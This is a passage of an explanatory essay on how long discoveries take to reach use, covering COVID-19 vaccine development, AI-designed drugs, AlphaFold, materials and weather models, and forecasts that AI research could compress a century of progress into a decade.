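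The American company Moderna began testing its vaccine in people two months after the virus's genetic sequence came out, and at first skipped one stage of animal testing. Another company, Inovio, continued animal studies during its Phase I trial. An Australian laboratory tested vaccines on animals for Inovio and Oxford University in a couple of months, work that normally took one or two years.

The trials in people overlapped too. The Oxford team got ethical approval for its first trial while animal tests were still under way. It had safety data from similar vaccines, so by April it could discuss a combined Phase II and III trial with regulators. That trial would add 5,000 people to the 1,102 in Phase I. Moderna, which had skipped some animal work, moved more cautiously and started with 45 volunteers.

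Policy work normally starts late, but regulators followed the COVID-19 vaccine trials from early on. They used rolling reviews, in which a company submits data as it becomes ready. Governments and manufacturers also worked on payment and distribution before anyone had a vaccine to sell. COVID-19 projects took priority over other work, and lockdowns had closed many of the laboratories that would otherwise have competed with them.

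The original matrix had no track for manufacturing, because manufacturing had not delayed any of the treatments that Hanney and colleagues had studied. For COVID-19 vaccines, it could have caused the longest delay. Moderna therefore planned to start production before its trials ended, with a target of a billion doses a year, and the Oxford team used some of its grants to begin expanding production. The doses would have been worthless if the vaccines had failed, but public money made that risk acceptable. The American government alone spent an estimated $18 billion to $23 billion on vaccine development (Mao, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2023, *Comparing research and development, launch, and scale up timelines of 18 vaccines*).

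The pandemic itself sped up the testing by producing cases quickly, and developers chose trial sites where infections were rising. Suppose a trial needs 150 cases of disease among 15,000 people who received a placebo. That takes one month if 1 percent of them fall ill each month, but ten years if only 0.1 percent fall ill each year. No improvement in procedure can supply that many cases of a rare disease.

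### The comparison with other vaccines

Mao and colleagues compared ten COVID-19 vaccines with eight others, including those against polio, Ebola and rotavirus. All their measures are for low- and middle-income countries.

| Stage | Clock starts | Clock stops | COVID-19 vaccines, median years | Other vaccines, median years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | idea for the vaccine | first approval | 0.90 | 14.16 |
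| Launch | first approval | first introduction or purchase | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Scale | first launch | 20 percent uptake | 0.92 | 7.53 |

The difference in development time is too large to be an accident of the sample, even though Mao and colleagues chose the eight other vaccines as examples rather than at random. Those eight took between 4 years (a polio vaccine) and 34 years (a Japanese encephalitis vaccine) to develop.

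The last row is less reliable. For the COVID-19 vaccines, "uptake" means doses countries had procured, while for some of the others it means doses people had received. By this measure, the Novavax vaccine reached 20 percent uptake about six months before its launch, which is possible only because orders were counted. The COVID-19 vaccines did spread unusually fast, but probably not as fast as the table suggests.

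### How much of the work was already done?

The main objection to treating this case as proof that lags can shrink dramatically is that it counts only the last part of the process. Moderna and BioNTech both relied on an earlier discovery about messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a chemical change to mRNA could keep it from setting off a harmful immune reaction. The first authorised vaccine came 15 years after that discovery, which is close to the usual lag for medical research.

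Oxford and Inovio had both worked on a vaccine against MERS, a related disease. The Oxford team had also planned its response to an unknown "Disease X". Since 2017, CEPI, an international fund, had supported both vaccines against known threats and methods that developers could adapt to new threats.

Messan, Sulima and colleagues (2023), in *The research foundation for COVID-19 vaccine development*, tried to measure this reliance on earlier work by collecting 6,946 papers on COVID-19 vaccines, which cited 68,352 other publications. Papers on coronaviruses received 3.1 times as many citations as those in any other field. The researchers also looked at what the 141 most productive authors had published in the ten years before the pandemic. Influenza, cancer and HIV were more common specialties than coronaviruses, which ranked fifth.

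The second finding is stronger evidence than the first. Messan and colleagues describe no cutoff date for the cited papers, so many of the coronavirus papers could date from the pandemic. Their collection also includes hundreds of papers on public health policy and attitudes to vaccination, which contributed nothing to vaccine design. They work for the US National Institutes of Health, which funds basic research and benefits from the conclusion that such research matters. Still, the publication records show that many of the scientists brought skills from their work on other diseases, and they could not have acquired those skills in a few months.

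Earlier research explains only part of the speed, though. An accelerated effort to produce an Ebola vaccine after the 2014 outbreak took five years from the start of Phase I, even though a candidate was ready for human trials. The COVID-19 vaccines went through the same stage in less than a year. Prior knowledge explains most of the time saved in design, but money, overlapping stages and high infection rates explain more of the time saved in testing and production.

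### What could other fields repeat?

Hanney and colleagues expected better research procedures to outlast the pandemic, but not the extreme concentration of money and attention. Moving one project to the front of a queue makes the others wait longer. More reviewers and trial sites would shorten the wait for everyone, but they would cost money.

Regulators can also accept more risk for a serious disease with no treatment. They did this for HIV by letting companies apply for approval before completing large trials, and HIV drugs had the shortest final phase of any group. For a mild illness with good treatments, patients have less to gain from taking the same risk.

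Platforms may be the most useful lesson, and Hanney and colleagues added them as a fifth way to save time. A platform is a method, such as mRNA, that developers can adapt to many diseases. Later products benefit far more than the first because much of the testing and factory design is already done. The FDA now plans to let companies reuse more of their data from one product to the next.

The cost of building a factory early depends on how often products fail. Suppose a factory costs $200 million and is useless if its product fails. If a company builds one for every candidate and 10 percent succeed, it spends $2 billion on factories for each success. If it waits until Phase III, where 58 percent succeed, it spends about $345 million per success. At the 84 percent rate for osteoporosis drugs, it spends about $240 million. Better predictions make it cheaper to start the next step before the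 last one has finished. AI could therefore shorten the path even though, as Teslo rightly says, better predictions don't speed up a trial directly.

### What a shorter lag would do for growth

Suppose the whole economy learned to apply discoveries sooner. If the technology in use today reflects everything discovered up to L years ago, then

applied technology at time t = discoveries made by time t − L

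growth of applied technology = growth of discoveries × (1 − dL/dt)

The growth of discoveries here is measured at the time they were made, and dL/dt is the change in the lag per year. If the lag is constant, dL/dt is zero and applied technology grows exactly as fast as discoveries did L years before. A long lag therefore makes an economy less advanced but doesn't slow its growth.

If the lag falls from 20 years to 10 between 2030 and 2040, it shrinks by one year per year, so dL/dt is −1 and growth doubles. In 2030 people use what scientists had discovered by 2010, and in 2040 they use what scientists had discovered by 2030, so twenty years of discoveries come into use in ten years. Once the lag stops falling, growth returns to its old rate.

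If discoveries add 1 percent a year to productivity, applied technology grows by 2 percent a year in the 2030s and by 1 percent a year after that. The economy stays ten years ahead of where it would have been, with productivity about 10 percent higher. Eliminating the remaining ten years of lag would raise productivity by about another 10 percent, after which no further gain could come from shortening the lag.

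A faster rate of discovery has no such limit, but the lag delays its effect. If AI doubled the rate of discovery in 2030 and the lag stayed at 20 years, applied technology would not grow faster until 2050. If the lag also fell to 10 years by 2040, the shrinking lag would double growth in the 2030s, and the faster discoveries would keep it doubled from 2040.

A shorter lag could permanently raise the rate of discovery if new discoveries depend on applying old ones. Suppose each generation of scientific instruments takes 10 years of research and then 20 years to reach laboratories, where scientists use it to develop the next. Cutting the 20 years to 10 shortens the cycle from 30 years to 20, which allows 50 percent more generations per century. Teslo describes a similar loop in medicine, where AI needs data from human trials to design better drugs, and those drugs need trials of their own.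 Amodei thinks that most major discoveries in biology don't have to be made in sequence. If so, scientists can pursue many at once, and slow trials would hold back the rate of discovery less than they delay each treatment.

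## Where has AI shortened that gap so far, and where has it not?

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Weather services, however, already use AI forecasts every day. Much of the difference comes from how long testing takes. A forecaster can check a forecast the next morning, while a drug company waits years to learn whether a drug works.

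### One drug, from target to trial

Rentosertib is a good case to follow because its developer, Insilico Medicine, has published dates for almost every step. The drug is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the damage but don't reverse it.

Insilico used one AI program to rank proteins by how likely they were to drive the scarring, based on data from diseased tissue, research papers and patents. TNIK, a protein cancer researchers already knew well, came near the top, but nobody had tested a drug against it for scarring. A second program then proposed molecules that might block TNIK, and chemists made and tested some of them. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2025) reports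 that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug. Insilico Medicine (2026) says this early work usually takes 2.5 to 4 years.

Insilico Medicine dates the target to 2019 in *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, and counting back 18 months from the drug candidate gives about August of that year. The company announced the first human doses in *AI-discovered Novel Antifibrotic Drug Goes First-in-Human* (2021) and the first patient in the final trial in a September release (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The expected dates come from *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

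| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| AI identifies the target | about August 2019 | – |
| Insilico names the candidate | February 2021 | 18 |
| First healthy volunteers take the drug | November 2021 | 9 |
| First patients join the Phase IIa trial | June 2023 | 19 |
| Last patient finishes Phase IIa | August 2024 | 14 |
| First patient starts Phase III | September 2026 | 25 |
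| Phase III results | December 2029 (expected) | 39 |
| Approval | September 2030 (expected) | 9 |

The whole path would take about 11 years. If the early work had taken the usual 2.5 to 4 years, the same schedule would end between late 2031 and early 2033, so AI may have shortened patients' wait by one to two and a half years. The later stages show no saving. The schedule allows 97 months from the first volunteers to the Phase III results, compared with the 95-month average that ASPE cites for the clinical phase. The wait between the end of one trial and the start of the next was 25 months, longer than the search for a target and a molecule.

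Channing and Ghosh (2025) write in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* that Insilico developed the drug in under 18 months. This is true only if development excludes human trials, and leaving them out makes the gain sound larger.

### What the trial found

*AI Meets IPF* describes the Phase IIa trial, in which doctors at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. They measured how much air each patient could force out after a deep breath. The 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres (95 percent confidence interval, 11 to 186). The 17 on placebo lost an average of 20 millilitres (95 percent confidence interval, a loss of 116 to a gain of 76).

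Combining the two intervals gives a rough difference of 119 millilitres, with a range from about −10 to 250. The result is promising, but chance could still explain it. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and the safety results were also mixed. Seven of the 18 patients taking 60 milligrams once a day had serious adverse events, compared with three on placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025). Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

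The Phase III trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. If half of them take the drug and lung capacity varies as much as it did before, the uncertainty in the estimated benefit will shrink from about 130 millilitres either way to about 43. That would be enough to confirm a benefit of 119 millilitres or show that the early result was due to chance, which even a better design program could not have done in 2021.

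### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

ProMarket, a publication on economics and business, reports that in a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, 80 to 90 percent succeeded in Phase I, against a historical norm of about half. About 40 percent succeeded in Phase II, which ProMarket calls ordinary. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the financial data company PitchBook gives the same Phase II figure but compares it with an industry average of 29 percent, which makes it better than average.

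It is also based on very few drugs. PitchBook counted only 10 completed trials by companies built around AI. Four successes in 10 trials would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, makes a fairer comparison by looking at AI and non-AI programmes at young companies of similar size. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase I, a much higher rate than for the non-AI programmes. The two groups had similar success rates in Phase II, and too few AI drugs had been through Phase III to compare.

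The pattern may arise because most of these programmes used AI to design a molecule against a known target. A well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe and to behave as expected in the body, which helps in Phase I. Phase II also tests whether the target matters for the disease, which a better molecule can't change.

Still, if Phase II results don't get worse, raising the Phase I success rate from 50 to 85 percent would get 70 percent more candidates to Phase III, though no sooner. Roland reports that development times across the industry rose in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, because companies left longer gaps between trials and the trials themselves took longer, partly due to slow enrolment.

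### Two drugs that are further along

Two other drugs have got further than rentosertib, though people may disagree about whether AI discovered them. Zasocitinib is a psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics. Nimbus and the software company Schrödinger designed it mainly by simulating the physics of how molecules bind, with some help from machine learning. In a direct comparison, 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 14 percent on a rival pill. The FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If no other candidate is approved first, whether zasocitinib counts as the first approved "AI-designed" drug will depend partly on how people define AI.

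AI shortened the time it took to notice that baricitinib, an arthritis drug, might help against COVID-19. The British company BenevolentAI used AI to search existing medicines for possible treatments, and suggested baricitinib in February 2020. The FDA authorised it for emergency use nine months later, in November, and fully approved it for COVID-19 in May 2022. Nine months is very fast, but most of the other stages were already complete or unusually short, because doctors had safety data from arthritis patients, factories were already making the pills, and the pandemic supplied plenty of people for trials.

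That makes finding new uses for old drugs one of the more promising ways to shorten the lag. But the number of approved drugs is limited, and a drug for one disease may well do nothing for another.

### What AlphaFold has brought into use

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the molecules in the chain. AlphaFold won an international prediction contest by a wide margin in November 2020. DeepMind released the program and a free database of its predictions in July 2021, and a year later the database covered about 200 million proteins.

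AlphaFold went from demonstration to general use as a research tool in less than two years. A biologist can look up a prediction in minutes and use it as a good guess when planning the next experiment, without needing regulatory approval or having to manufacture anything. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A later version also predicts how proteins interact with DNA and small molecules, at least 50 percent more accurately than earlier methods, according to Channing and Ghosh.

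AlphaFold has not yet led to an approved drug. A 2023 paper by Feng Ren and colleagues, *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery*, shows how much work remains after a protein's shape is known. The researchers used the predicted shape of a protein linked to liver cancer to find a molecule that attached to it. They did this in 30 days and had to make only seven molecules, but the result was only a starting point for chemists. A protein's shape can show where a drug might attach, but not whether attaching there would help or harm a patient.

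Researchers are now trying to use AI models to predict how whole cells respond to drugs and genetic changes, which would replace some of those later experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, describes several such models released in 2025 and notes that scientists still have to confirm their predictions in the laboratory.

### The dispute over new materials

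In November 2023 DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. Outside researchers had made 736 of them, about one in 3,000. Because they did so independently, their work shows that some predictions were right, but not that GNoME got any material made sooner.

The same month, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues at Berkeley described the A-Lab in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. It used AI to choose recipes, robots to mix and heat powders, and software to identify the products. In 17 days it made 41 of 58 target compounds, which the paper called novel.

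Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues then went through the results one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. The disagreement is about how to identify a powder. The laboratory shone X-rays through each sample, and its software matched the pattern to the predicted crystal. Many of the predictions had two metals in a regular arrangement, but in a real sample the two metals often share the positions at random, and chemists may already know the random version. The two versions can give very similar X-ray patterns, so the software could mistake a known compound for a new one.

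Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley group, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, and argued that the point was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did make powders around the clock, but it doesn't support the claim of novelty. The criticism is useful because it shows which step needs work. If a laboratory makes compounds faster than anyone can reliably identify them, the delay only moves from making them to identifying them.

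Once a compound has been identified, it still has to be turned into a useful product. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. To replace the material in a battery, for example, a new compound has to be cheap to make and survive years of charging. Neither paper described a product in use.

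### Weather forecasts

Traditional weather forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate the physics of each one, which takes a supercomputer. AI models instead learn from decades of past weather. Huawei's Pangu-Weather showed in November 2022 that this approach could compete with the best conventional forecasts. A little over two years later, in February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model as part of its regular service.

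Stanford HAI reports that the recent model FourCastNet 3 produces a 60-day global weather forecast in under four minutes, 8 to 60 times faster than earlier approaches. Another model, Aardvark Weather, replaced the whole chain of steps from observations to forecast with a single system.

This was an easy case for several reasons. Forecasters had a long record of observations to learn from and could test a new model on thousands of past days before relying on it. The organisation adopting the model already employed people who could judge it. It could also run the new forecasts beside the old ones and compare them every day, so it never had to take a large risk.

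### Proofs about software

Programmers usually test software by trying it on many inputs, which can miss an input that breaks it. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has some property for every input the proof covers, but it has been too slow for most software. The best-known example of formal verification is seL4, the kernel (central part) of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify.

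In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Anthropic did the work with a partner company, Theorem.

The time Claude spent on a library can't be compared directly with the 20 person-years spent on seL4 to calculate a speed-up, because many of the new proofs cover much less. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's code does exactly what a detailed specification requires. One of the new proofs, for a library for RISC-V chips, shows that test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error, provided they do one thing at a time and the input is below a set size. In the insurance office, this would be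 like proving that the claims software never crashes on a claim of up to ten pages, while the seL4 kind of proof would show that it always pays the right amount. The seL4 team also had to invent many of its methods, which Claude could build on.

The new result is still important because memory errors are a common way for attackers to break into computers, and few libraries would ever have got 20 person-years of attention. A computer can check a finished proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, but people still have to check that the proof is about the right property. Users then have to install the corrected version, and many organisations run old software for years.

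### A new attack on cryptography

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results by an internal Claude model. People are adopting this kind of cryptography because it should resist future quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time.

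"Quasi-polynomial" describes how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. For a problem of size n = 1,000, an exponential attack taking 2^n steps needs about 10^301 steps, a quasi-polynomial attack taking n^(log₂ n) steps needs about 10^30, and a polynomial attack taking n³ steps needs a billion. These formulas are examples and are not the ones in the paper. A quasi-polynomial attack can therefore be a great advance in theory and still be far too slow to use.

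Experts assessed the results quickly. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment*, published the same month, found that the attack did not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though the group expected the attack to improve. By 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets those standards, had said it remained confident in them. Computers had already checked the proofs, so the experts could concentrate on what the proofs meant for real systems.

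Replacing cryptography takes much longer than assessing it. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the codes that now protect most internet traffic. NIST asked for replacements in 2016 and published its first standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's discovery. Banks, governments and equipment makers still have to find and replace the old codes everywhere they use them, including in devices that nobody has updated for years. If AI finds a practical attack before they finish, attackers will benefit from the shorter gap first.

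### Diagnosis in a simulation

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses illness. The system and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for doctors who could consult reference materials. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reports that on more typical emergency cases the AI scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent.

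These are large differences, and the emergency cases matter more because doctors see many more patients like those. But no patient received treatment because of the system's answers. Each published case ends in a known diagnosis, while many people who see a doctor have nothing seriously wrong. If 1,000 people came in with headaches, one had a tumour, and the system wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, about 50 people without a tumour would be sent for scans. In practice, a doctor can also refer a puzzling patient to a specialist or wait a week to see what happens.

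To find out whether the diagnostic system helps, researchers would have to use it with some patients and not others, then compare their outcomes. Hospitals would also have to settle who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. Microsoft first described an earlier version in June 2025, so even getting from first report to journal publication took 16 months.

### The queue moves to the next stage

When AI speeds up one stage, work tends to pile up at the next, as has already happened in scientific publishing. Monthly submissions to arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it called the limit a stopgap and complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions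 to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* in Times Higher Education. A limit per person can do little if most of the growth comes from people who post only one or two papers.

Stanford HAI found that in several fields AI can propose more ideas than scientists can test, and that experiments have so far confirmed few AI discoveries. Scientists are reluctant to spend money testing an AI system's hypothesis without good reason to think it will work.

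How much having more ideas helps therefore depends on how well someone can rank them. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 ideas a year and 5 percent of its ideas are right, so it confirms two or three. If AI raises the number of ideas from 60 to 600 without improving them, the laboratory still confirms two or three and leaves 550 untested. But if AI can pick out 50 ideas of which 20 percent are right, the laboratory confirms ten with no extra experiments.

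Insilico's own pipeline similarly has many more drugs at early stages than at late ones. By July 2026 the company had named 31 candidate drugs. Regulators had cleared 13 for human trials, eight were in Phase I and one was about to enter Phase III. Most of the 31 are too recent to have got further, so these numbers are not evidence of failure, but each drug that succeeds will need its own patients and years of trials.

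In a poll by the Pistoia Alliance, an association of life science companies, 54 percent of respondents saw the greatest benefits from AI in teams that write regulatory submissions and reports (Buntz, 2026, *Pistoia Alliance on why 69% of life sciences firms can't measure AI's impact*). Another 21 percent chose research analysis, and 13 percent chose the automation of experiments and scientific workflows. Only 1 percent found value in AI projects in the "wet lab", where scientists handle chemicals and living cells. The poll took place at a conference of 300 industry leaders, so it didn't sample the whole field. The shares also suggest that each person picked one answer, so people who chose another area may still have found AI useful in the wet lab.

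Regulatory documents are long, follow templates and mostly repeat what is already in a company's files, so it makes sense that language models help write them. The effect on the gap is probably small, because a company that writes its application three months faster gets its drug to patients at most three months sooner, after many years of trials.

### Are the main barriers social?

Channing and Ghosh argue that social and institutional problems often hold back AI in science more than technical ones do. Researchers keep data in formats that other people can't use, partly because tidying a dataset does little for their careers. Funding goes to hundreds of narrow projects instead of a few calculations that many fields need. Biologists often want to know why something happens, while machine-learning specialists often want an accurate prediction.

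AlphaFold is their best example. Its developers used shared protein data, and since 1994 researchers had been testing their methods against one another in the same contest, under the same rules. Without these, DeepMind would have had much less to learn from and no agreed way to show that it had succeeded. The two people proposing this remedy work at Hugging Face, which hosts shared models and data, so they have an interest in it, but the history supports their argument.

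Treatment takes up a small part of the clinical trials of Insilico's drug rentosertib. Patients took it for 12 weeks in Phase IIa and will take it for 52 weeks in Phase III, about 15 of the 97 months from the first volunteers to the final results. Phase I also needed some treatment time, but most of the rest goes on planning, finding patients, analysing results and waiting between trials. Doctors enrolled the 71 patients of Phase IIa in nine months. At that rate, enrolling the 320 patients for Phase III would take more than 40 months, but Insilico's schedule leaves at most 27 because the last patient needs a year of treatment. Using more hospitals could speed up enrolment, and agreeing on the next trial before the last one ends could shorten the wait between trials.

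But reforming funding or careers would not shorten the 52 weeks, because doctors need to know whether the benefit lasts. The A-Lab's problem with X-ray patterns was not mainly social either. Channing and Ghosh also wrote in 2025 that AI systems largely searched and summarised existing papers, which is less true now that Claude can prove things about software that nobody had proved before.

People can find out quickly and cheaply whether the AI was right about the proofs and the weather forecasts, but not about the drugs. Where checking is slow or expensive, AI has mostly shortened the stages before the test.

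| Field | Stage that AI has shortened | Stage that now limits use |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | finding a target and designing a molecule | human trials and the gaps between them |
| New uses for old drugs | noticing a possible use | trials for the new disease |
| Proteins | working out a protein's shape | learning whether acting on the protein helps patients |
| Materials | proposing compounds and making samples | identifying the samples, then finding a use and a cheap way to manufacture |
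| Weather | calculating the forecast | collecting observations and acting on warnings |
| Software security | finding bugs and writing proofs | choosing what to prove and installing the corrected code |
| Cryptography | finding attacks and checking the mathematics | replacing the codes already in use |
| Diagnosis | reaching a diagnosis in simulated cases | trials with real patients and rules on responsibility |
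| Scientific papers | writing | moderation, review and testing of the claims |

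## Could AI research produce a century of progress in a decade?

Technology as a whole could advance much faster even if each new drug still spent years in trials. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse predict a century of progress in a decade, starting soon after AI systems can together do as much research as all human researchers. They use an equation to calculate how much research effort this would take, and argue that AI could supply far more.

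### From researchers to progress

Economists call the equation an idea production function:

growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, measured as total factor productivity (TFP), and S is research effort, the effective number of researchers. The constant α sets the scale.

The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.7 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work.

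The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. At their value of 2.4, doubling the level of technology cuts the same researchers' rate of progress to less than a fifth of what it was. This value comes from research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on growth between 1930 and 2015. The value of λ is an assumption that Bloom's team also made, because past growth figures can't easily separate the two effects.

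Progress stays steady only if research effort grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The steady rate is

growth of A = λ × growth of S / β

With the number of researchers growing by 4 percent a year, technology improves at a rate of 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year. Over a century, it improves about 3.5-fold.

To fit that century into a decade, technology has to grow by 12.5 percent a year. The extra research effort comes in two parts:

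- Progress first has to become ten times as fast. Because λ is 0.75, this takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times as much effort.
- Effort then has to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4 to keep up with ideas that get harder to find ten times as fast. Over ten years, that multiplies it by 1.4^10, or about 29.

Together, these require about 620 times today's research effort by the end of the decade. That figure assumes growth compounds once a year, and with continuous compounding it would be about 1,200. Effort also can't increase 21-fold immediately, so MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it would have to roughly double every year, reaching about 1,000 times today's level after ten years.

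### Where the effort would come from

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to make the same contribution. In early 2025 they estimated that this effort could grow 25-fold a year if trends continued. Models of a given ability were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow that growth through greater numbers of AI researchers, even if none became smarter.

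They describe this growth as 600 times faster than that of human research, because 2,400 percent a year is 600 times 4 percent. Comparing doublings is more useful. AI research effort would double between four and five times a year, while human research effort doubles about every 18 years, so AI research effort would still double about 80 times as fast.

For the decade after AI matches human research, they make two forecasts. The aggressive one assumes that AI speeds up its own improvement.

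| Growth per year | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power used to run models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

Even the conservative forecast is about 16,000 times the 620 that the equation requires, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would produce more than 300 years of progress in the decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000 to allow for equipment shortages and slow experiments, but the forecast still easily exceeds it. One passage gives the conservative forecast as ten billion-fold, which doesn't match their table, but the argument works with the table's smaller number.

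The margin is large enough that the estimate of AI growth doesn't need to be exact. A much bigger uncertainty is whether the equation still holds when research effort grows a millionfold, which has never happened.

### What 2026 has added

The evidence since early 2025 mostly suggests that AI is becoming a capable researcher sooner than MacAskill and Moorhouse expected. They cited METR's finding that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, and estimated that within three to six years AI would be able to automate many tasks that take an expert up to a month. METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, meaning that they succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long.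 At this pace, the time horizon would reach a working month, about 160 hours, in roughly nine months. But these tasks have checkable answers, and a 50% success rate is too low for work that nobody checks.

Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rise is more informative than the exact level. Leading 26 percent of the work doesn't make research 26 percent faster. If that share of the work took no time and everyone moved to the rest, research could go at most 1.8 times as fast, based on the weak-link arithmetic for production with an elasticity of 0.5.

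Algorithms have improved faster than the forecasts assumed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the conservative forecast. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Progress therefore depends less on whether companies can keep building larger data centres, though researchers also need computing power to find and test better algorithms.

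AI has already improved some of the software used to build AI. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) collects examples up to March 2026. Google's agent AlphaEvolve sped up a key piece of Gemini's training software by 23 percent. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small language model for two days. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11 percent.

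People were still making the deeper discoveries. In a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, 77 successive records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, and AI systems had helped with only four recent ones. Two of the AI contributions saved about 1 percent each, while a new training method that people devised saved 21 percent. These examples are already old for this field. METR found in November that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

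None of this shows that AI contributes as much research effort as the world's roughly ten million human researchers. AI companies are also an unusually easy place to use AI in research. Laboratories that grow cells and teams that run particle accelerators have much more work that the models can't do.

### Can more thinking make up for a shortage of experiments?

Research needs laboratories, equipment and time as well as thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by dividing research effort into thinking, C, and physical inputs, P:

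S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The figure of 0.7 comes from labour's share of research spending, which is about 70 percent. If physical inputs don't grow at all, thinking has to increase 80-fold at the start instead of 21.5-fold, and then grow by 57 percent a year instead of 40 percent. Over the decade, that is a total increase of about 7,400-fold instead of 620-fold. The conservative forecast is still more than a thousand times larger.

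However, this equation assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. Multiplying C by 1,000 always multiplies research effort by 126, even if the laboratory has only one microscope and a long queue to use it.

Benjamin Jones models the limit differently. In his model of AI in research, an exponent called θ sets how much the weakest links hold back the whole. Jones cites estimates of θ for hundreds of fields of science and technology, with a median of about −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Those estimates come from differences between the people in research teams, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

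The table shows the largest possible speed-up in this model if machines become infinitely good at the tasks they do. Jones assumes that machines account for a third of research spending today.

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| none | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

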